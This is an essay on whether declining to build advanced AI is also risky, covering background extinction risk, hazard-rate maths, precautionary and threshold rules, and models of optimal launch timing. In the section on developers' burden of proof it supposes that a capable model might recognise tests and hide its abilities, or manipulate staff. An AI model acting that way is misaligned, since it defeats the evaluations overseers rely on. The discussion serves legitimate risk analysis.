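# No zero-risk option: extinction risk without advanced AI and what it implies for decisions to build it

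## The argument that declining to build AI is not safe either

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period, such as the next hundred years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have always contributed to it. In the twentieth century people added nuclear weapons, and biotechnology may add engineered pandemics. Many researchers now include advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts in most fields. They worry mainly that its developers could lose control of it.

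Some people conclude from the risk of human extinction that nobody should build advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) because they think extinction would almost certainly follow. Others would forbid it even at a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and the strictest would forbid it at any chance at all. A common objection to these bans is that a world without advanced AI is dangerous too.

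### The objection, and three conclusions people draw from it

Background risk is the extinction risk that would remain if nobody built advanced AI. With that term, the objection runs as follows:

1. Background risk is greater than zero.
2. Advanced AI might remove part of it, for instance by helping to counter new bioweapons or to prevent wars.
3. Anyone who declines to build advanced AI therefore leaves in place some risk that AI might have removed.
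4. So declining to build advanced AI is a risky choice too.

The current formulation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper argues that building superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level in virtually every domain, and declining to build it each carry their own hazards, so the choice is not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture".

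Economists had already made a similar point about growth in general. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2020 paper, quoted in the online post *Book Review*, that "it is stagnation that is risky". In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise a growing literature that weighs technology's benefits against its dangers but assumes that stagnation is perfectly safe.

The argument is hard to fault, partly because its conclusion is so modest. Suppose that the background risk of extinction over the next century is 1%, and that building AI carries a 20% chance of extinction but would eliminate every other extinction risk if it went well. All four steps of the argument would hold, but building the AI would still be twenty times as dangerous as not building it. People who use the objection usually want it to support a stronger conclusion, and there are three candidates.

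The most modest version of the argument is that nobody can follow a rule demanding zero extinction risk. If every available option carries some risk, such a rule forbids everything, including doing nothing. This version assumes only that some extinction risk exists without advanced AI, so it would hold even if AI had no benefits. But it defeats the rule only as worded. An opponent of AI can instead propose "do not create a new risk of extinction", which anyone can obey by not building AI. A critic of the original rule would then have to show that this one is wrong too.

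A much bolder conclusion is that building AI could lower total extinction risk. Whether it would depends on the size of the risks involved. For example, an AI might halve a background risk of 10% over some period to 5% if all went well. If building the AI carries a 3% chance of extinction, total risk falls to about 7.9% (3%, plus 5% of the remaining 97%). If building it carries a 20% chance, total risk rises to 24%. Defending the conclusion therefore requires estimates of both the background risk and AI's own risk, and some reason to think AI would reduce the other dangers instead of aggravating them. Even an AI that eliminated every other danger could not lower total risk if its own risk exceeded the background risk it replaced.

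Other people grant that AI would raise extinction risk and argue that its benefits, such as cures for disease and great wealth, could justify the increase. Better forecasts cannot settle that, because the answer depends on how much a benefit is worth when everyone's survival is at stake. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how sensitive the answer is, using models in which a planner weighs faster growth against a higher chance of extinction. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) A parameter θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When θ is above one, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When θ is one or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends more on the speed of growth. This is because the standard utility function for such models puts an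 upper limit on the value of consumption when θ is above one, which limits how much extinction risk growth can justify.

Someone can accept any of these conclusions without accepting the others. A person who agrees that a zero-risk rule is unworkable might still think AI far too dangerous to build. Someone else might think AI would raise extinction risk but want it anyway because of the people it would cure. Evidence that nuclear war is likelier than most people suppose would strengthen the case that AI could lower total risk, provided AI would help prevent nuclear war, but it would not show how much risk a cure for cancer is worth.

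### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The risk of extinction in a world without AI depends heavily on the period considered. The hazard rate is the probability of extinction per year, given survival so far. The true rate is disputed, but suppose for illustration that it is 0.1%. Humanity's chance of surviving a hundred years would then be 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of extinction. Over a thousand years, the chance of extinction would be about 63%.

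Cumulative risk is what the hazard rate adds up to over the whole period. At 0.1% a year it comes to 0.1 after a century and 1 after a millennium. It is not itself a probability, since humanity can die out only once and a plain sum counts some of the danger twice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of their paper, set out the conversion. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the cumulative risk H up to time T is the area under the hazard curve, and the probability of catastrophe P follows from it:

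$$H = \int_0^T \delta(t)\,dt, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

Putting 0.1 and 1 into the formula gives back the 9.5% and the 63%.

A constant hazard rate, however small, makes extinction certain eventually, but a rate that falls fast enough leaves some chance that it never happens. The table compares a hazard rate that stays at 0.1% a year with one that starts there and halves smoothly every century.

| Period | Chance of extinction, constant rate | Chance of extinction, rate halving every century |
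| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 13% |
| 10,000 years | over 99.99% | 13% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against stagnation on the grounds that long-term survival is possible only if cumulative risk stays finite, which requires the world to keep getting safer. A civilisation that froze its technology today would freeze its hazard rate too, at some level above zero, and would eventually succumb. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

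This result has two limits that matter for AI. It concerns technology advancing evenly on all fronts, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it does not cover speeding up some technologies alone. They also measure existential risk, which includes other permanent and complete losses of human welfare as well as extinction. The objection is strong against giving up advanced AI forever but much weaker against delaying it, since at 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting carries about one percentage point of extinction risk (see the top row of the table).

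### State risk and transition risk

Waiting matters more for some dangers than for others. Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits him as the distinction's apparent originator. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* gives the example of a world with no defence against asteroids, where the risk is proportional to the time people spend in that world. A step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020), comes from passing through a change. The standard example is the first launch of a superintelligent system. Bostrom compared this kind of risk to a minefield, which is no safer for someone who crosses it quickly. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about his book,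 said that people need to address state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks sustainably.

In these terms, the objection to abstaining is that refusing a transition risk means staying exposed to state risks. Delay allows time to make the transition safer, but state risks accumulate in the meantime. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a year of alignment research (work on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) would cut AI's transition risk by about one percentage point. If so, waiting another year reduces total risk as long as all other dangers together add less than one point in that year. Natural dangers add only about 0.0001 of a point on Ord's estimates, but human-made dangers could add far more. McAleese calls his rate of progress very uncertain. He also assumes that a well-aligned superintelligence could eliminate all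 further risks, which is about the most generous version of the objection's second premise.

Bostrom's book shows that someone can accept background risk without favoring haste. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, he argued in 2014 that fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable, in large part because he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself.

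Transition risk also weakens the economists' case against halting technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a future of risky experiments, each with a fixed chance of disaster. Running the experiments sooner doesn't change the overall probability of disaster, but never running the most advanced ones lowers it. So if most of the danger comes from transitions, a civilisation that stops developing new technology can be safer than one that continues.

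AI development carries both state risk and transition risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on pausing AI development, models a state hazard from keeping systems at a given level of capability and a step hazard from rapid jumps to a higher one. Its baseline assumption is that unpaced development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with the two hazards contributing equally. By the formula above, that is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and either hazard alone would give a 50% chance. In this model, a pause stops the step hazard at once, but the state hazard continues at the frozen level of capability, falling as safety knowledge grows. Stopping partway would therefore add a new state risk to the existing ones from asteroids and nuclear warheads.

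### Individual death and human extinction

The claim that the world without AI is not safe can also mean that everyone now alive will die, which is easily confused with the claim that humanity could go extinct. Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within little more than a century unless medicine finds a way to halt ageing. Those deaths would not end humanity, because other people will have been born in the meantime, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are warning of an event that would leave nobody alive.

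The mathematics of hazard rates applies to both a person and humanity, but a person's hazard rate rises with age, so without a cure for ageing their death is certain. Humanity as a whole does not age in that way. Its hazard rate could fall towards zero, and it could last for a very long time even if each of its members still died after a normal lifespan.

The benefits people expect from AI bear on two separate claims, that AI could lower total extinction risk and that its benefits could justify a higher risk. A working defence against engineered plagues would bear directly on the first claim. A cure for ageing would support the second, because it would save an enormous number of lives but leave the danger from an asteroid or an engineered plague unchanged.

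Which of the two matters more depends partly on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, a choice is judged by its effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Extinction is then terrible mainly because it kills those people early, and ageing kills them too. On an impersonal view, the loss of all later generations also counts, which makes extinction far worse than the same number of ordinary deaths. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which works out when a launch would be best for people now alive. In a note to the online version, he explains that he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". Haggstrom attacks that choice in *Full speed ahead!*. He cares about future generations himself, and thinks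 most people's preferences differ a good deal from the narrow concern with their own well-being that Bostrom's analysis assumes. He also objects that Bostrom never asks whether the people whose lives are at stake would consent.

### Two tests and four views

Much of the disagreement is about which of two tests an act has to pass. The added-risk test judges an act by the extinction risk it creates, whatever other risks it removes. Building an AI with a 3% chance of killing everyone fails this test, even if the AI would otherwise cut background risk from 10% to 5%.

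The net-change test is whether an act makes total extinction risk higher or lower than it would otherwise have been. The same AI passes, at least if "otherwise" means a world that never builds AI, because total risk falls from 10% to about 7.9%.

Different answers to these questions lead to four views on the objection. Absolutists apply some version of the added-risk test and hold that no one may add to the risk of extinction, whatever the benefit. Others judge by total extinction risk, so they hold that building AI is right if it makes humanity more likely to survive and wrong otherwise. A third view, found in Bostrom's 2026 paper, is that saving people now alive can justify a higher extinction risk. Still others think there are better options than racing or abstaining, such as delaying the most dangerous systems while speeding up vaccines and other protective technologies.

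## The view that no one may add to the risk of extinction

Absolutists do not have to think extinction is likely. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone can still hold that nobody may build it, however many diseases it would cure.

### Why extinction might differ from every other risk

The best-known case for this view comes from the debate over nuclear weapons. In *The fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that all earlier risks had stayed "within the frame of life", because some people remain to rebuild after a lost war or a plague. Extinction would leave nobody, and every human purpose would fail at once. Schell also imagined a substance that sterilised everyone on Earth but did them no other harm. Humanity would then end without anyone dying early, so the loss of all future generations is separate from the deaths of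 people now alive. He concluded that "we have no right to gamble" with extinction and that people should treat the possibility as though it were a certainty, because the stake is in effect infinite and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity".

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion about technology in general. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his rule that nobody may ever let humanity's existence be "made a stake in the hazards of action". Jonas thought people's power to change the world was growing while their ability to foresee the results was shrinking.

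Another argument, made in the online essay *On extinction risk over time and AI*, is that people who accept one extinction gamble for its benefits will probably accept the next one for the same reason, and a long enough series of gambles ends in extinction. The essay compares this to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars per round survived. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred is about one in 80 million, so the size of the prize hardly matters. The essay concludes that people have to refuse now, because if they promised to stop later, the same reasoning would justify putting it off again.

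That argument supports a limit on the total risk better than it supports a limit of zero. Someone can accept one gamble and refuse the rest. Humanity could even survive an endless series of gambles if the risks shrank fast enough. If the first carried a 2% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, humanity would have about a 96% chance of surviving them all. A reader commenting on the essay adds that AI might end the series, since a successful launch could make the world safe enough that nobody needs to gamble again.

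Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a smaller gamble. A passenger is in a taxi with their two closest family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. OpenAI released it the day after the date on the paper.

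Häggström acknowledges three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, the stakes on both sides are far larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers for permission. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. That is debatable for the larger stakes, since the jump looks crazy partly because five minutes is worth so little. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital lay across the canal, a 1% risk might be worth taking. The example is a strong argument against risking lives for a trivial gain, but someone who thinks AI would prevent a nuclear war will not consider the gain trivial.

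### Three rules that an absolutist might follow

"Never risk extinction" can mean at least three different things, and the fact that the world is dangerous without AI affects each of them differently:

1. The zero-risk rule: never choose an option that carries any extinction risk.
2. The minimising rule: choose whichever option has the lowest total extinction risk, before considering anything else.
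3. The no-creation rule: never create extinction risk yourself.

### The zero-risk rule and the precautionary principle

Nobody can follow the zero-risk rule, with or without AI. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe. He mentions Sarajevo in 1914, where a wrong turn and a chance meeting helped to start the First World War. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, nobody has a duty to choose a zero-risk option, because no such option exists.

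Schell's appeal to infinity has a similar problem. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, an early draft of a workshop paper, Rendall (2017) points out that any chance of an infinite loss, however small, is itself infinitely bad. Burning more fossil fuel might bring about a catastrophe. But cutting emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. Both options are then infinitely bad, so an infinite stake gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Rendall proposes treating the loss as enormous but finite, which makes the probabilities matter again.

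The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the same kind of criticism of environmental law in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He objects to a strong form of the principle that requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He accepts the weak form, which holds that regulators need not wait for proof of harm. Sunstein argues that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because regulation can create dangers too, and the principle then forbids both the activity and the regulation. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also delays good drugs that would have saved lives. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. Tight limits on arsenic in drinking water may push up the price until some people dig private wells, where the water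 can contain more arsenic.

The strong principle would forbid building AI, because AI might kill everyone. It would also forbid declining to build AI, because a plague that AI could have stopped might kill everyone.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein chose an implausible version of the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the objection that he assumes both that any risk triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. Most formulations concern only severe threats, and in many historical cases one option was plainly more dangerous than the other. The article does accept Sunstein's point that a precaution should not leave people facing a greater overall threat. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a rule about who bears the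 burden of proof. Under this rule, a company may not sell a chemical until it has shown that the chemical is safe. Regulators can follow such a rule without paralysis because it gives them a default decision.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrowed the principle in another way, using a decision rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that one option will bring either $100 or a bullet, and another will bring either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, maximin recommends the second option, and most people would agree. Gardiner recommends maximin only under four conditions:

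- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic ones.

An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants this kind of strategy. Sunstein is fairly sympathetic to Gardiner in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), but he doubts that AI meets the second condition. In his view, eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He adds that precautions can create uncertain risks too.

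Background risk makes maximin even harder to apply. If a world without AI could also end in extinction, building and declining have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. An opponent of AI could appeal to the fourth condition and argue that extinction is a realistic outcome of building AI but not of, say, a nuclear war. The case for precaution would then depend on how dangerous the world is without AI.

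### The minimising rule

Some option always has the lowest extinction risk, or ties for it, so people can follow the minimising rule at least in principle. The rule gives avoiding extinction the absolute priority that Schell wanted, but it doesn't always forbid AI. In the earlier example, an AI with a 3% risk of its own lowered total risk, so the rule would require building it, while one with a 20% risk raised the total and would be forbidden.

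*On extinction risk over time and AI* shows how easily an absolutist can arrive at this view. The essay argues that people must refuse extinction gambles from now on, but it allows two exceptions. One is for AI that would convincingly lower the overall risk of extinction, for instance by helping nuclear powers to disarm or the world to move to clean energy. The essay calls this a long shot but worth investigating. By allowing this exception, it objects only to increasing the total risk, not to creating a risk as such.

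The other exception is for fates worse than extinction. The essay's example is a repressive government that uses AI to take over the world and makes everyone live in the conditions of George Orwell's *1984*. People at American AI companies sometimes argue that they must stay ahead of China to prevent something like this. The essay allows people to risk extinction to avoid such a future if it is likely enough. This is a larger concession than the first, because it gives up the premise that extinction is the worst thing that can happen. An absolutist who accepts it has to compare the chance of extinction with the chance of permanent tyranny, and many people will claim that their project prevents a tyranny.

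Putting extinction before everything else also has consequences outside AI. One consideration has "lexical priority" over another when no amount of the second can outweigh the first. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) gives the example of a theory on which a single artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of relief for people with barely tolerable lives. If even a tiny chance of a masterpiece takes priority, all charitable donations should go to art, since almost anyone might produce one with enough training. The minimising rule would similarly require governments to close hospitals if doing so lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Rendall cites the economist William Nordhaus's warning that people who treated such disasters as infinitely bad might fight preventive wars over barely detectable shifts in power in the far future.

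### The no-creation rule

Opponents of AI have good reason to prefer the third rule, because it seems that anyone can obey it by not building AI, whatever other dangers remain. Critics who want to refute the rule have to argue that creating a risk is no worse than leaving one in place, which is a separate moral question.

A strict ban on creating extinction risk would still forbid ordinary activities, because it makes no exception for minute chances. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that someone who plays outside might catch a disease that goes on to cause human extinction. Huemer makes the general point that almost any action has some probability of being almost any kind of action. If it is always wrong to break a promise or to take any chance of breaking one, then everything a person does is wrong, because it might violate a promise they have forgotten.

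Many efforts to protect humanity also create some risk. A laboratory that grows a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine might let it escape. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Even a global ban on advanced AI might require governments to threaten force against a country that broke it, and threats between nuclear powers carry some risk of war. A strict version of the no-creation rule would forbid all of these, including enforcing the ban.

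Rendall's argument offers a reply to the everyday cases. In most ordinary choices, people have no more reason to think that acting is dangerous than that abstaining is. Crossing a street might start a war, but it might equally prevent one. Greenhouse emissions and nuclear war are different, because there are well-understood reasons to expect one course to be more dangerous than the other. Rendall therefore defends Jonas's ban as a practical rule covering a small number of truly apocalyptic gambles. The rule is meant to stop people from taking such gambles lightly, and it is justified because following it will usually have better results than weighing each gamble separately.

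This defence is sensible, but it excuses the pedestrian by weighing the catastrophes a walk might prevent against those it might cause, and the added-risk test ignores the risks an act removes. If those risks count when someone crosses a street, it is hard to see why they shouldn't count when someone builds an AI. An absolutist who wants to excuse the pedestrian without weighing risks this way has to say that some risks are too small to matter.

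### The retreat to a threshold

Häggström accepts that some risks are small enough to take. He would not object to a driving manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone in the taxi, and he says that if GPT-5 had the same chance of ending civilisation, it would hardly be worth raising an eyebrow. So there must be a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk somewhere above 10⁻³⁰.

Häggström finds it hard to say where the limit on acceptable risk should lie. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If the calculation includes the 10¹⁶ future people that Bostrom once estimated Earth could support, the figure rises to 10 billion. But Häggström doesn't think such calculations settle the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes leads to notorious puzzles, like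 Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. He also sees no need to appeal to distant generations when everyone now alive is at risk. He doesn't state his own limit, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk from AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

Huemer describes an awkward consequence of setting a risk threshold. Suppose the limit is 2%, and two acts each carry a risk just below it. Each is permissible if its benefits are large enough, whether or not anyone performs the other. But performing both carries a risk of nearly 4%, which is over the limit, so the two acts together are forbidden.

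With AI, this is a practical problem. Häggström warns that if Altman may accept a 2% risk for GPT-5, he may presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies may accept it for their own models. (He takes the 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed it as a limit for AI development as a whole.) If every release carries the same risk p, given that humanity has survived so far, the chance of surviving n releases is:

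$$S_n = (1-p)^n$$

If each release carries a 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of survival is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, at which point extinction is more likely than survival. The table shows the effect of a lower limit.

| Risk per release | Survival after 10 releases | Survival after 100 releases | Releases until survival falls below one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
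| 2% | 82% | 13% | 35 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

These figures probably overstate the danger of frequent small updates. A minor revision of a model that has been in use for months is unlikely to be as risky as a major advance. The risks are also correlated, since one release turning out to be safe is some evidence that the next one built the same way will be too. But neither point justifies giving every release its own 2% allowance. To keep the total risk over 35 equally risky releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

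Anyone who sets a limit on total risk must decide whose releases count towards it. Huemer considers a similar limit on the risk of punishing innocent people. If every jury had to count the risks that all earlier juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise towards certainty as more trials took place. If each jury counted only its own members' past verdicts, the same evidence could convict a defendant before one jury and not before another. The same dilemma arises for AI companies. If they share one allowance, the first few can leave none for the others. If ten companies each use up a separate 2% allowance, the total risk is about 18%. But a shared limit seems more workable for AI than for juries, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems and a regulator could divide the allowance among them.

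Defenders of absolute moral rules have another answer to Huemer's problem. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that moral constraints protect people as individuals, not as a group. A court system will certainly punish some innocent people over the years, but it may impose only a small risk on any one of them. This argument helps when each act endangers a different person, but not with extinction, because every release endangers the same eight billion people, and each person's risk grows with the total risk.

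### The burden of proof on developers

Häggström thinks that AI developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it. They usually try to show this by testing the model. His example is the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which covers four dangerous abilities: hacking, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting autonomously. The company rates the model from low to critical on each ability and takes the highest rating as the model's overall risk.

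Häggström argues that such tests cannot meet the burden. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Developers would then have to know that the model was not deceiving them before they could trust the results, which makes the procedure circular. Testing also requires giving the model to employees first, and they may be its first victims if it is dangerously good at manipulating people.

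He isn't reassured by the lack of disasters so far, since no model has been capable enough to seriously challenge the tests. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. In practice this is close to a ban, because he says no available method could provide those guarantees. Unlike a rule against all extinction risk, though, it could be lifted by new evidence.

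Placing the burden of proof on developers also means that AI shouldn't be built when nobody knows the risks. Someone worried about engineered pandemics could instead demand that opponents of AI prove the world is safe without it, which the opponents couldn't do either. Häggström's choice makes most sense if the danger from AI is much larger than the danger from everything else, as he believes, or if people who create a risk owe others more than people who leave an existing one alone do.

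### How absolute a threshold can be

An absolutist with a threshold still differs from someone who weighs every risk against its benefits, because the absolutist holds that no benefit can justify a risk above the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, for example, a company could not defend a 10% chance of extinction by promising to cure cancer. But the idea that extinction risk differs in kind from all other risks is harder to maintain once benefits can justify some of it. A large enough benefit could justify a 1.99% risk, but no benefit could justify a 2.01% risk.

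Huemer prefers to drop the absolute priority. If a finite weight W counts against an act that is certain to cause some harm, then a weight of p × W counts against an act that has a probability p of causing it. Extinction can then have an enormous weight, enough to forbid almost any gamble with it, and there is no sudden jump at 2%. But an absolutist would have to accept that a sufficiently large benefit could in theory outweigh any risk.

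The threshold matters most when the benefit is itself a reduction in extinction risk. Under a 2% limit, a strict absolutist would have to forbid the AI that carries a 3% risk but lowers the total from 10% to 7.9%, even though humanity would be more likely to survive with it.

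## The view that total extinction risk is what counts

Häggström borrows the 2% limit from Scott Aaronson, who originally applied it to risk accepted in exchange for knowledge. Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* (2023) defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept if everyone could then learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI that year, admitted that his own might be as high as 0.02.

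Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said so. He then gave an estimate that matched the number, putting the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He later explained in *On being wrong about AI*, half in jest, that he had taken the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. The estimate covers only the classic scenario in which an AI pursues a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and destroys humanity along the way. He thinks a catastrophe in which AI plays some lesser part is much more likely.

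The Faust parameter measures how much danger someone would accept in exchange for knowledge, so it belongs with the view that benefits can justify a higher extinction risk. But Aaronson's reason for continuing AI research also involved weighing one danger against another. He put the chance that AI would play a central part in saving humanity at about 2% as well, or perhaps higher. Even before AI, he thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and ecological collapse. He favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". If AI's chances of saving humanity and of causing an existential catastrophe are both exactly 2%, though, it leaves humanity's prospects of survival about where they were. His conclusion therefore requires either that the chance of saving humanity is higher or that AI's other benefits count for something.

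### Why the cause of extinction might not matter

People who judge by total extinction risk hold that extinction is bad because everyone dies and no later generations are born. That is equally true whether the cause is a virus, a nuclear war or an AI.

The AI in the earlier example carries a 3% extinction risk of its own but lowers the total risk from 10% to 7.9%. Refusing to build it would raise every living person's chance of dying in an extinction by about two percentage points, or roughly 170 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Anyone who cared only about surviving would choose to build it. An absolutist would have to tell those eight billion people to accept the larger danger because someone would have caused the smaller one.

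Aaronson gives a historical example of what can happen when people consider only one danger. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste. In his view, they made nuclear plants so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause today's climate crisis.

Judging by total extinction risk means considering more than two options, including waiting, because an AI that is too dangerous to launch today might be safe enough in twenty years. This view doesn't inherently favour AI, and it doesn't have to give survival absolute priority.

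### How long to wait

A simple model shows when waiting stops being worthwhile. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits its central condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026). Binder's model makes these assumptions:

- Background risk has a constant hazard rate of r per year.
- Humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it likes.
- A system launched at time t is safe with probability q(t), which rises as safety research advances.
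- A safe system ends all further extinction risk, and an unsafe one kills everyone.

Humanity succeeds if it survives until the launch and the system is then safe. The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−rt), so the chance of success is:

$$P(t) = e^{-rt}\,q(t)$$

Differentiating shows how that chance changes with a little more waiting:

$$P'(t) = e^{-rt}\left[q'(t) - r\,q(t)\right]$$

Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as q′/q is greater than r. Safety research has to raise the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard reduces the chance of surviving until launch. If another year would raise q from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%, it is worth waiting that year unless background risk is above about 2% a year.

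Now suppose that the launch risk, p = 1 − q, falls exponentially at a rate k. Safety then improves at a rate of kp, and waiting stops paying when kp = r(1 − p). Solving for p gives the risk at which humanity should launch:

$$p^* = \frac{r}{k+r}$$

The starting risk does not appear in this formula and affects only how long humanity has to wait before the launch risk falls to p*. The table assumes that the launch risk starts at 50% and, with k at 0.1, falls by about a tenth each year. For natural hazards, it uses a risk of one in 870,000 a year, an upper limit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from research on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species.

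| Background hazard per year | Risk at which to launch | Years of waiting | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 870,000 (natural hazards only) | 1 in 87,000 | 107 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 9% | 17 | 23% |

In every row, launching today would mean a 50% chance of extinction. Even a background hazard of 1% a year, far higher than most estimates, justifies waiting 17 years.

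Slow progress in safety research can make the best wait longer or shorter. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and launching today carries a 50% risk. If the launch risk falls by only 1% of its value each year, humanity should wait 170 years and launch at a risk of 9%. If it falls by 0.1% of its value each year, humanity should launch immediately. Another year of research would lower the launch risk by 0.05 percentage points, but the background hazard during that year would lower the 50% chance of success by the same amount.

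In the model, launching is the better choice even if the risk from AI is stuck at 90%. This is odd, since someone who thinks AI safety is nearly hopeless would presumably prefer never to launch. The result depends on a constant hazard rate, which makes extinction certain in the long run without AI, so a 10% chance of survival is better than none. But the world might become safer without AI. If a hazard of 0.1% a year halved every century, humanity would have about an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely, and launching an AI with a risk above 13% would lower that chance.

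The rule can also mislead because it takes only the near future into account. Following it might mean launching this year because research has stalled, even though a breakthrough ten years from now would have made the wait worthwhile.

A threatened country would accept more risk than humanity should. Suppose its government sees a 1% chance each year that nuclear war will destroy the country, while the annual risk to humanity as a whole is 0.1%. The best time for the government to launch advanced AI would be when the launch risk is 9%, 22 years before the best time for humanity, and everyone else would bear that risk too.

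For the same reason, safety research could backfire. A new technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% might prompt the government to launch at once, at eight times the risk that is best for humanity. If other countries would otherwise have had time to negotiate a treaty, the technique could make extinction more likely. (Bostrom's 2026 model applies similar reasoning to individuals, who face a much higher hazard because they age.)

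The most uncertain number is k because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. With k at 0.1, the launch risk halves about every seven years. Gan's scenario, based on judgements by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is far more optimistic. In it, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. At that speed, with a background hazard of 0.1%, the best choice in Binder's model would be to wait only about two and a half years and launch at a risk of about 1 in 2,900. If Gan's figure is roughly right, a short delay could do a great deal of good.

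### The comparison using Ord's estimates

McAleese made an early comparison of this kind in 2022, using Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. He assumed that research would lower this risk by one percentage point a year, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

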